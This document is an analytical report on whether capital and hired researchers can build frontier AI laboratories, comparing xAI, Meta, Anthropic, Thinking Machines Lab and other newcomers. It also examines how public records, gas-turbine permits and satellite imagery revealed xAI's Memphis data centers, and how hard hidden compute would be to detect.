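| xAI | March 2023 | $59 billion spent on assets, including X's | 12 founders, later total unclear | Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft | Grok 4, July 2025: slightly ahead | Behind the leaders, and renting chips to them |
| Meta (new laboratory) | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI; $72 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, company-wide | Just under 3,000 in October 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple, Scale AI | Muse Spark, April 2026: about two months behind | Claims that Muse Wonder is at the frontier |
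| Anthropic | 2021 | $0.7 billion by April 2022, tens of billions since | About 160 in mid-2023 | OpenAI | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: ahead | One of the leaders |
| Inflection | 2022 | $1.5 billion | About 70 in early 2024 | Google DeepMind | Inflection-2.5, March 2024: about a year behind | Left the race in 2024 |
| Microsoft (hired team) | March 2024 | About $650 million for the Inflection deal | Most of Inflection's 70 | Inflection, Google DeepMind | MAI-1-preview, August 2025: 13th on LMArena | Sells rivals' models alongside its own |
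| Reflection AI | 2024 | Over $2 billion | About 60 in October 2025 | Google DeepMind | Beam, 2026: below the frontier | Among the leading Western open-weight developers, by its own account |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | 33 on LinkedIn in July 2026 | OpenAI, Apple | None released | Apparently still no model |
| Amazon (hired team) | June 2024 | Reportedly $330 million for the Adept deal | About two-thirds of Adept's staff | Adept, Covariant | Nova 2 Pro, December 2025: behind | Sells rivals' models alongside its own |
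| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion, with $5 billion or more under discussion | About 30 at launch | OpenAI | Inkling 2 Small, November 2026: level with Grok 4.6, well below the frontier | A strong open-weight developer |

### Meta's new laboratory

Meta had run an AI research group since 2013. It also had huge data centers and had created PyTorch, the software that many laboratories use to build models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, about as many as xAI had in Memphis at the time. Meta's case therefore raises a narrower question than xAI's, which is whether a company that already has machines, tools and engineers can make better use of them by buying new research leaders.

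Llama 4 is a case where years of growth evidently didn't guarantee a good model. When Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it never released. In February 2025, xAI, then less than two years old, had matched the best released model on a hard science test using a cluster similar in size to Meta's.

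Meta may also have had less organizational depth than its age suggests, since a laboratory can lose much of its expertise while keeping its data centers. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the first Llama paper had left the company.

Zuckerberg responded with spending that few others could match. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Kahn and Goldman (2026) wrote in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Meta's pay packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Meta disputed at least one such report, but its offers were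 clearly large enough to draw founders away from other startups. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence and Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines Lab, both for Meta.

Despite the pay, at least two researchers went back to OpenAI within about a month of joining Meta. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's original research group, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company. When Meta laid off AI staff that October, it mostly spared the new hires, so it lost existing know-how even as it paid to bring in more.

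Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after it opened. Muse Spark scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the best models from Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed Muse Spark's score about two months earlier, so Meta lagged by about as much as xAI would that August. Meta also said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Some of that gain must have come from methods the whole industry had since adopted, but Meta had clearly stopped falling behind.

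In July it released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, with better coding and computer use. Its most ambitious models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that Meta had trained them at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data center. Wang called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world." Meta's own benchmark results supported this, but Fried noted that independent tests had not yet confirmed it. After the LMArena episode, it seems sensible to wait for those tests.

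The evidence for a smaller model is somewhat better. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) used Artificial Analysis' results to compare Muse Ember with similar models. Muse Ember matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, although the cost was an estimate. A developer can't get that result just by using more chips, so the new team seems to have learned to train models efficiently. It may also have distilled Meta's larger models.

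Meta's record at first fits the Penrose effect quite well. It went a full year between Llama 4 and its next major model while it hired fast and reorganized. But it recovered sooner than a pessimistic reading of the theory might suggest. Meta still employed thousands of people who knew its data centers, tools and data, so the new researchers did not have to build everything from scratch. Its record is good evidence that money can replace a laboratory's research leadership, but much weaker evidence that money can create a laboratory from nothing.

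Meta also spent an extraordinary amount, with capital expenditure of about $72 billion in 2025. The investor newsletter *Anthropic Files for IPO📈, Meta’s $95B Raise💸, OpenAI at $1.25T💰* (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026) reported in October that the company planned to raise another $95 billion by selling shares. Zuckerberg controls Meta, as Musk controls SpaceX, so he could keep spending after an embarrassing failure, when an ordinary board might have stopped.

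### Anthropic and what its founders brought with them

Anthropic is the main counterexample to the idea that a frontier laboratory needs many years of growth. A group that had worked together at OpenAI founded it in 2021. By that December, it had published research on a language model with 52 billion parameters. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude was the weaker model, but a year later Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on LMArena. Anthropic had reached first place on a major ranking about three years after its founding, and it has stayed at or near the frontier since.

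Anthropic seems to have brought most of its organizational depth from OpenAI. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research. Tom Brown was lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. They had done large training runs together, remembered which experiments had failed, and had practice deciding what to try next.

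Anthropic's founders could not take OpenAI's code, data, cluster or written records with them. They had to replace all of these, and they had a working large model within a year. This suggests that a good team can rebuild its tools fairly quickly. Nobody knows how long a company that started with good tools would take to build a good team.

The research on star analysts found that moving with colleagues helps. But the Drexel group soon broke up, while all seven of Anthropic's founders stayed for at least four years. Perhaps it mattered that Anthropic's founders had chosen one another and shared a reason for leaving, largely a concern about AI safety. A company that recruits people through separate job offers can't easily reproduce those conditions.

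Anthropic also started at a good time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, the leading language model when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and that Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as many. A group that leaves a leading laboratory today has to raise far more money before it can train a competitive model, and its knowledge goes out of date while it raises the money. OpenAI was also small in 2020, so a handful of people could take a large share of its knowledge with them.

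Anthropic also relied on capital. By the time of Claude 3 Opus, it had raised or been promised more than $7 billion, much of it from Amazon and Google. xAI spent about $6 billion on long-lived assets in 2023 and 2024, and took only 23 months to match the frontier on one test. xAI was faster, but Anthropic was better at staying at the frontier, which is where a stable team would be expected to help most. Anthropic's success may also have helped keep its team together, because people have less reason to leave a laboratory that is doing well.

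### Thinking Machines Lab: a similar team with a different result

Thinking Machines Lab comes closest to repeating Anthropic's founding. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it in February 2025 with five co-founders, whom Contrary Research lists as Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Most of them had worked together at OpenAI. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion, then the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history, at a valuation of $12 billion.

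At least three of the six founders left within a year, Tulloch first. According to The Decoder, Murati announced at a staff meeting in January 2026 that she had fired Zoph, the chief technology officer; Metz and another researcher resigned by message during the meeting. OpenAI hired all three. Accounts of why Murati fired Zoph conflict, and OpenAI said it did not share her concerns. Стаценко reported in Russian, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, that a third of the team had left by November.

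Thinking Machines lost half of its founders in one year, while xAI still had nine of its eleven co-founders after two. xAI later lost a larger share, and Musk pushed some people out himself. But hired founders evidently leave other owners too, which weakens the case for blaming Musk for what happened at xAI.

Kahn and Goldman suggest that employees leave new laboratories because these companies can't match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay, offer riskier shares, and may struggle to get enough GPUs. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines' staff told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the departures, though unclear product plans had also frustrated some employees. The researcher also thought OpenAI might have been trying to disrupt Murati's fundraising.

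If that explanation is right, Thinking Machines lost people partly because it had too little capital, not because capital can't hold a team together. Two billion dollars, though a lot for a startup, is not much in a bidding war with Meta. Anthropic's founders didn't face the same temptation at the start, because nobody was offering AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

The company released its first model, Inkling, six months after the January departures. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, and states that it is "not the strongest overall model available today". 董, in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the design drew on DeepSeek-V3 and that later training used data generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The small team saved time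 by using open work from two Chinese laboratories, as a knowledgeable team can under the theory of absorptive capacity.

Inkling was close to xAI's model of the same month on at least one test. On Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them, Inkling was rated 1,257 and Grok 4.5 was rated 1,271. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of d points means that the higher-rated model wins this share of comparisons:

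share = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 14-point lead would win 52 percent of the time. The top model, Claude Sonnet 5, would beat Inkling about 61 percent of the time.

Thinking Machines Lab released its next generation in under four months. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the new model 31 points on version 5 of its index, 18 more than Inkling Small. Grok 4.6, released 12 weeks earlier, also has 31, and Grok 4.7 has 35. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the gain to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pretraining and one large run of reinforcement learning. However, the new model writes about four times as much text per task as its predecessor. It also does poorly on long terminal tasks, as Grok has, scoring 13 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 30 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at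 its medium setting.

xAI's parent has spent roughly thirty times what Thinking Machines is known to have raised. The comparison is unfair to xAI in some ways, since many of its chips now earn rent and Thinking Machines can rent chips without paying for buildings. But on this index xAI's extra billions bought a lead of about four points over a much poorer newcomer. That is what one would expect if money gets a laboratory most of the way and then helps less and less.

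Investors don't seem to regard the departures as fatal. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, cited one of the company's backers in reporting talks in September on raising $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. The round was still in preparation in November. Meanwhile, the company has kept releasing models, including one small enough to run on a laptop (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*).

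### Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It planned to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026 and that 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer. That is over $200 million per listed employee, although the LinkedIn count probably omits some staff.

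Nvidia then invested, reportedly another $5 billion, after seeing some of SSI's secret research. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money should let SSI increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Nvidia's engineers are competent to judge SSI's research, but Nvidia also gains when a company it funds buys its chips.

SSI had published no research in its first two years, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) noted. In August 2026, one of its investors said he had tried what would be the year's most important new model, and others guessed that it was SSI's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also expected a launch soon, but none seems to have followed. SSI is betting that a few excellent researchers with many chips don't need a large organization. If that worked, it would be important evidence that capital can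 substitute for organizational depth. So far there is no result to judge, and SSI's long silence is consistent with either a breakthrough or a failure.

Reflection AI chose an easier target. Former Google DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded it in 2024, and it had about 60 employees when it raised $2 billion in October 2025. Its first model, Beam, shows that about two years and a few billion dollars can produce a good open-weight model. Reflection has not yet had to stay near the frontier for several model generations.

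### The teams that Microsoft and Amazon hired

Inflection is a useful comparison because the same leaders worked under two different owners. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started it in 2022 with DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan and investor Reid Hoffman, and they raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 Inflection announced that Inflection-2.5 reached over 94 percent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 percent of the training compute. That was impressive for a team of about 70, but GPT-4 was a year old and Anthropic had just released a better model.

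Less than two weeks later, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The remaining company switched to selling AI tools to businesses. Inflection's technology had been close enough to the frontier to be worth buying, but its chatbot, Pi, had too few users to fund the next round of models.

At Microsoft, the team had a much richer owner and most of its members had moved together, but it still took 17 months to release its first large language model, MAI-1-preview. The model entered LMArena's text ranking in 13th place. Microsoft had trained it on about 15,000 H100s, roughly as many as xAI used for Grok 2 a year earlier. Microsoft's circumstances make this weaker evidence against buying teams. Its agreement with OpenAI restricted its work on the most advanced AI until October 2025, and it could already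 use OpenAI's models, so it had less reason to hurry than a newcomer whose survival depended on its own model.

Amazon tried something similar in June 2024, when it hired David Luan and much of the team from Adept, a startup that built AI agents. Two months later it hired the founders of Covariant, a robotics company. Amazon's Nova models improved considerably by December 2025 but did not reach the frontier. Luan left in early 2026, and Rohit Prasad, who had led Amazon's work on large models, had already announced his departure. Pieter Abbeel, one of the Covariant founders, took over research on frontier models.

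Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. For both companies, buying access to somebody else's frontier models was cheaper and safer than building their own. Their weak results are therefore better evidence of how hard the owner needs to try than of whether money can build a frontier laboratory. Musk and Zuckerberg, who both tried very hard, came closer to building one.

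### Where the cases agree and where they don't

Every company in the table that has released a model produced a respectable one, usually within two or three years. That supports the view that money and experienced people can get a newcomer close to the frontier. But all nine companies hired people who had already built advanced AI systems, so the table has no example of a well-funded newcomer that could not recruit such people, perhaps because it was in the wrong country or wanted to stay hidden. The theory of tacit knowledge makes its clearest prediction about that case.

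Spending does not predict who leads. Anthropic began with much less money than xAI later spent, and Meta had far more than either when Llama 4 disappointed. DeepSeek built a frontier-class model on a modest budget with an established team. But no company has stayed at the frontier cheaply. Anthropic now spends enormous sums on compute, some of it on xAI's chips, so capital seems necessary even for a laboratory with plenty of organizational depth.

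The cases differ most in what happened after prominent people left. Inflection's effort at the frontier ended when its leaders left, while xAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all lost prominent people and then released much better models. One difference is that Inflection lost nearly everyone at once, whereas the others kept enough people to carry on and had the money to hire more. So whether the founders' deputies stay may matter more than whether the founders do. However, these records can't rule out that the better models would have come sooner if the founders had stayed.

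### The companies that the table leaves out

All nine newcomers in the table became famous for their founders, funding or models. This probably makes capital look more effective than it is, because a startup that raised a few hundred million dollars and quietly gave up would not be listed. Adept appears only because Amazon hired its team. Other newcomers are too new to include. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a laboratory that started in late 2025 and has raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and compute. Later comparisons may well include it only if it succeeds.

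Choosing well-funded companies creates a bias in the other direction too, because it leaves out teams that do well with little money and so makes capital look more necessary than it is. The newcomers with the most money also often start with the most experience. SSI and Thinking Machines, for example, could raise billions because their founders had already helped build OpenAI. Comparing such companies with poorer startups would attribute some of the effect of experience to money.

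Nine companies is also a small sample, and so far only one of them, Anthropic, has clearly stayed at the frontier for more than a year. If each company had the same independent chance of doing so, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from 0.3 to 48 percent.

The cases also aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it looks. Microsoft's team came from Inflection. Meta hired founders from both SSI and Thinking Machines, so its gain was partly their loss, and Nvidia has invested in several of the others. Even if one very rich company can catch up by hiring away another newcomer's best people, five may not be able to do it at once.

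## Public records and imagery: how visible the spending was

Most people in Memphis first heard of xAI's plans on 5 June 2024, six weeks after crews had started work and less than seven weeks before the company began training there. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose city council district includes the site, learned about it from the evening news, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). Other council members found out that day or the night before.

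### What outsiders knew, and when

Some officials had known about the project for months. The New York Post's *Elon Musk’s AI startup plans to build multibillion-dollar supercomputer in Memphis*, citing Bloomberg, reports that xAI began talks with Memphis officials in March. The mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities knew, and the utility officials xAI briefed signed nondisclosure agreements. The council had no vote on the project because, according to ProPublica, xAI did not ask for tax incentives, so elected bodies had nothing to review.

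News that Musk wanted a supercomputer came out slightly earlier, but without a location. On 26 May, The Information reported on a presentation to investors. According to Quartz, Musk said in the presentation that he wanted the supercomputer running by the fall of 2025. Training began 57 days after that report, although anyone relying on it would have expected more than a year's notice.

Local reporters soon had better dates. The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall*, published the week after the announcement, cited a source who thought an August 2024 start was possible. On 2 July, *Memphis xAI to be complete in late July, early August* (Surrett and Hardiman, 2024) reported that construction was half finished. The head of the chamber of commerce had declined to identify the site at the June announcement because of "global security concerns", but local news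 reports soon named the old Electrolux factory.

The table shows the warning time from each record to 22 July 2024, when training began, and to 17 February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3.

| Record | Date | Days before training began | Days before Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of a new road at the site | 24 April 2024 | 89 | 299 |
| Press report of Musk's pitch to investors | 26 May 2024 | 57 | 267 |
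| Public announcement | 5 June 2024 | 47 | 257 |
| At least 16 gas turbines on site | 12 June 2024 | 40 | 250 |
| Press report that construction was half finished | 2 July 2024 | 20 | 230 |
| Utility's map of the substations | 9 July 2024 | 13 | 223 |
| Press report that the full grid supply had approval | 10 November 2024 | None | 99 |
| Application for an air permit | 3 January 2025 | None | 45 |
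| Air permit | 2 July 2025 | None | None |
| SpaceX's prospectus | 20 May 2026 | None | None |

The satellite image was the earliest sign of the project, but only in hindsight, because it showed a new road beside an old factory where few people had any reason to look. In practice, outsiders learned the cluster's location and rough size from the press report and the announcement, about eight months before the model came out. That was timely notice relative to the release, but they had much less notice of when the cluster would start running.

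There was more warning at the second Memphis site. The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* describes contractors cutting down pines in front of an empty warehouse in late February 2025, before the public knew what the building was for. The sale of the property on 7 March pointed to xAI, and the first cluster there started running around 19 October, more than seven months later.

### Property, company and utility records

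CTC Property, an xAI affiliate, bought the second site in March 2025 for almost $80 million. Its name is also on the air permit for the first site, so anyone who compared the two documents could connect the sites. The deeds for the first site were less helpful because xAI only leased the building. They showed that a property investor had bought the factory in December 2023, before xAI chose it. Property records can show where a project is and how much floor space it has, but not how many chips are inside.

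Utility records gave a better idea of the project's size. WREG reported that the head of MLGW, the city's utility, told the council xAI would need about 150 megawatts (MW), on a system that normally peaks at 3,000 MW in summer. This was consistent with xAI's figure of 100,000 GPUs. After public complaints, MLGW issued fact sheets, one of which described plans for a recycled-water plant and large batteries.

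In July 2024 the utility published a satellite picture of the site, marking an 8 MW substation and the location of a planned 150 MW one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows how an analyst could use this picture to estimate the capacity of a third substation, visible in later images. The third was about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility had announced plans for that amount in May 2025.

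These records also showed where the grid was falling short. After xAI announced in December 2024 that it would expand to a million GPUs, the utility's chief executive warned the council that the expansion might not be possible, Fortune (2025) reported. A careful reader could have guessed from this warning that xAI would generate more of its own electricity.

But outsiders could not see everything. NPR, which produced the Michigan Public story, could not get the utility's seven contracts with xAI through a records request because the requester was not a citizen of Tennessee. LPM (2024) reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies Memphis, did not approve the full 150 MW until November 2024, by which time the cluster was already running.

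Grid records reveal little about how much power a site uses if it generates its own. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Colossus 2 still had no utility power in May 2026. A year earlier, the city's utility had been studying options for the site that ranged from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, so its documents gave a rough idea of how much power xAI wanted but not how much it was using.

### The gas turbines

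Gas turbines are large, hot and usually subject to air permits, so xAI's turbines are publicly documented in more detail than anything else it bought. They are also the best evidence on whether public visibility slowed the company down.

Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote in a letter to Musk that at least 16 turbines were at the first site by 12 June 2024. Michigan Public reported at least 18 in September. None had an air permit. The county health department said it could regulate such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for these. The EPA said it had issued no permits and was looking into the matter.

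xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it that July, about a year after it had started training. The Federation of American Scientists states that xAI received an offer of permits in 2024, but that is hard to square with what both agencies said at the time.

The application covered fewer than half of the turbines on the site. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center on 31 March 2025 show 35. (Pallone's letter dates the growth to 35 a year later, which the photographs rule out.) A separate count used thermal images, which show which turbines are hot, and found 33 running, so it was hard to argue that most of the 35 were spares.

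By October 2025, only 12 turbines were visible at the first site. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the removals to public complaints, while Cleanview links them to the new substations, which made the turbines less necessary. Both probably played a part.

Much the same happened on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI generates power for Colossus 2. The turbines there sit on trailers, and Mississippi's environmental regulator treated them as mobile equipment that needs no permit for up to a year. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it regards even portable turbines as stationary sources. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026), published in February, included thermal drone footage showing that xAI was still running turbines without permits. The state granted a permit in March, but it was for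 41 permanent turbines that xAI had not yet installed.

On 14 April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. Nobody outside the company seems to have known how many turbines the lawsuit covered. Taft (2026), in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, took a count from emails between the regulator and a consultant, which the Southern Environmental Law Center had obtained through a records request. Reuters also relied on regulators' correspondence in *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). Pallone used court exhibits. The highest count comes from the company, in SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*.

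| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | 13 starting up, 16 planned | xAI's consultant, writing to the regulator |
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | Court exhibit |
| 6 January 2026 | At least 27 | Court exhibit |
| April 2026 | 33 | Plaintiffs' belief when they sued |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | Emails reported by Taft |
| 9 May 2026 | 57 | Court exhibit |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |
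| June 2026 | 60 | Court exhibit |
| July 2026 | 59 | Reuters |
| Undated, probably summer 2026 | 69 | SpaceXSI |

In May 2026 the satellite count was closer than the regulator's list to the number that later emerged in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, points out how far the July figure exceeded xAI's own statements. The consultant's emails had also been out of date from the start. On 6 September 2025 the consultant described a plan for 17 turbines in total, when 18 were apparently already on site. Pallone wrote that the lawsuits had provided some of the only transparency into how xAI was operating. He also asked Musk for a complete list of the turbines, but as a member of the minority party he cannot compel the company to answer.

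None of this stopped the project. In mid-May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. Scientific American reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted a sworn declaration. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power at Colossus 2 doubled between early April and mid-June.

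The court has since refused twice to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, both times in October. The judge first denied a request from the Trump administration (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). She then rejected xAI's own request and affirmed that the NAACP has standing (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she also found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

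xAI has agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, as the permanent plant replaces them, and to fit better emission controls. Public attention may therefore have made the power supply cleaner, but it hasn't made it smaller. Visibility gave people grounds to object, and the law gave them a slow way of doing so, while xAI could install dozens of turbines in a few weeks.

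### What satellites showed

Satellites are useful mainly because a company's cooling equipment has to be outdoors. In images at about 50-centimeter resolution, an analyst can see substations, the round exhaust stacks of turbines and the large circular fans of cooling towers. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers usually show up only in images sharper than 30 centimeters. Epoch AI argues that the massive chillers are hard to hide, and it uses their number and size to estimate how much power the computers they cool can draw.

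Estimates of power capacity from cooling equipment are rough. For the first Colossus site, they ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, around an expected capacity of 300 MW. TechSpot reports that an estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. But estimates can also be close. Epoch AI notes that the chillers at Colossus 2 in 2025 indicated about 200 MW, and SpaceX's prospectus, published the following May, put the first cluster there at about 210 MW.

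Images can also expose exaggeration. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of a new site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked satellite images and found that the foundations were unfinished at the start of that month and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

Satellites can't show which chips are inside a data center or who is using them. Anthropic took over all of the first Colossus site around June 2026, yet Epoch AI found no major changes there between February and mid-June except some solar panels. Epoch learned of the new tenant from Anthropic's announcement. Thermal images add a little, because they show which parts of a site are active. SatVu, which sells them, says its images can distinguish working chillers and transformers from dormant ones.

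The Information reported that employees of a rival data center company flew over the first Memphis site to get a closer look at its turbines and find clues about its cooling. They apparently thought that public sources weren't enough.

### Suppliers, job listings and securities filings

Suppliers like to advertise large customers, but usually only after the work is done. Nvidia published its account of the Colossus network after xAI had started training on it. Power equipment suppliers sometimes revealed more about future plans. Cleanview reports that xAI accounted for about 1,140 MW, or 67 percent, of the order book of Solaris, a turbine rental company. That was a useful sign of how far xAI planned to expand, but it left out anything xAI bought from other suppliers.

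Hiring revealed less about the cluster. In September 2024 xAI was running one of the world's largest AI clusters, in Tennessee, but it had 37 job openings, mostly in California. Data centers need few staff, and Microsoft says it employs about 50 people at each of its own. Press reports on senior researchers were more useful because they often appeared within days of a departure, but they contained little about the engineers who worked under those researchers.

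SpaceX's prospectus was the most precise source. It gave the number and type of chips in each phase of Colossus 2 and the terms of Anthropic's contract. It also listed a deal to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and orders for another $925 million of turbines through 2029. But it appeared more than 20 months after the first cluster was finished, and only because SpaceX wanted to sell shares to the public. It also left out the founders' departures.

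Outsiders could estimate xAI's spending in several ways, but they had almost no way to judge how well it was using the money. The best-known evidence of its efficiency, a model FLOP utilization figure of 11 percent, came from a leak.

### Whether anyone would find a secret data center

xAI was not trying to hide. It kept the local council in the dark for months, but Musk soon announced each milestone to millions of people. A newcomer that wanted secrecy would make no such announcements and might never sell shares to the public. Outsiders would have to rely on imagery, electricity data, chip sales and people willing to talk.

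Researchers often learn about a data center from the news and only then look at pictures of it, so one that got no coverage would be harder to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists news, satellite imagery and earlier research as its starting points. TechSpot reports that some facilities don't appear in any news story, rumor or database. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since many of the buildings look generic.

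Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about large sites. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect a data center above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has hidden it. Cooling towers make such a site recognizable. They are common on very large commercial buildings, but a 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have them.

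Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the classifier could do worse on deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

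A frontier training run would need a site well above the threshold. Even at 40 percent utilization, a site with 10,000 H100s would take four years to train a model like Grok 4, which would be badly out of date by then. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations, about twice the size of Grok 4's, would need roughly 20,000 H100s and 32 MW to finish in two years at one site, even on generous assumptions. Satellites can readily detect a site of that size.

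Chip sales provide another check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hidden cluster larger than both Memphis sites combined, which had about 670,000 chips in mid-2026. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The data centers that Epoch AI had located held 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for the largest ones.

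*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give governments more information, including several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. The proposal argues that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace. It also argues that power lines to large data centers should be visible from space, and that any large site today is unlikely to get its electricity through buried lines. These arguments are plausible, but tracing chips depends on cooperation that a private researcher or a single city would not have.

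### Rented computing and smaller sites

A newcomer's spending is harder to see if it rents chips instead of building a data center. Before Colossus, xAI was renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle, according to the New York Post's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. xAI had no factory, turbines or permits in its own name for those chips, and satellite images of Oracle's data centers would not have shown that xAI was training a model there.

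When a company rents computing power, the cloud provider knows who is paying and roughly how much they use. Several of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make cloud providers check their customers' identities or report on the use of computing power. Neither requirement would help if the provider also wanted secrecy, or if a company owned its own cloud. Currently, outsiders usually learn about rentals from press leaks and securities filings.

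Koopmanschap and Barten describe how sites become harder to spot as they get smaller. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. A single small site cannot train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but developers can spread a training run over many sites, although this requires some extra computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that chips are becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the computing power that can run on less than 10 MW doubles every 18 months and grows tenfold in five years. About 500 data centers worldwide already exceed 10 MW, so finding a large one does not show that anything unusual is happening inside. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centers.

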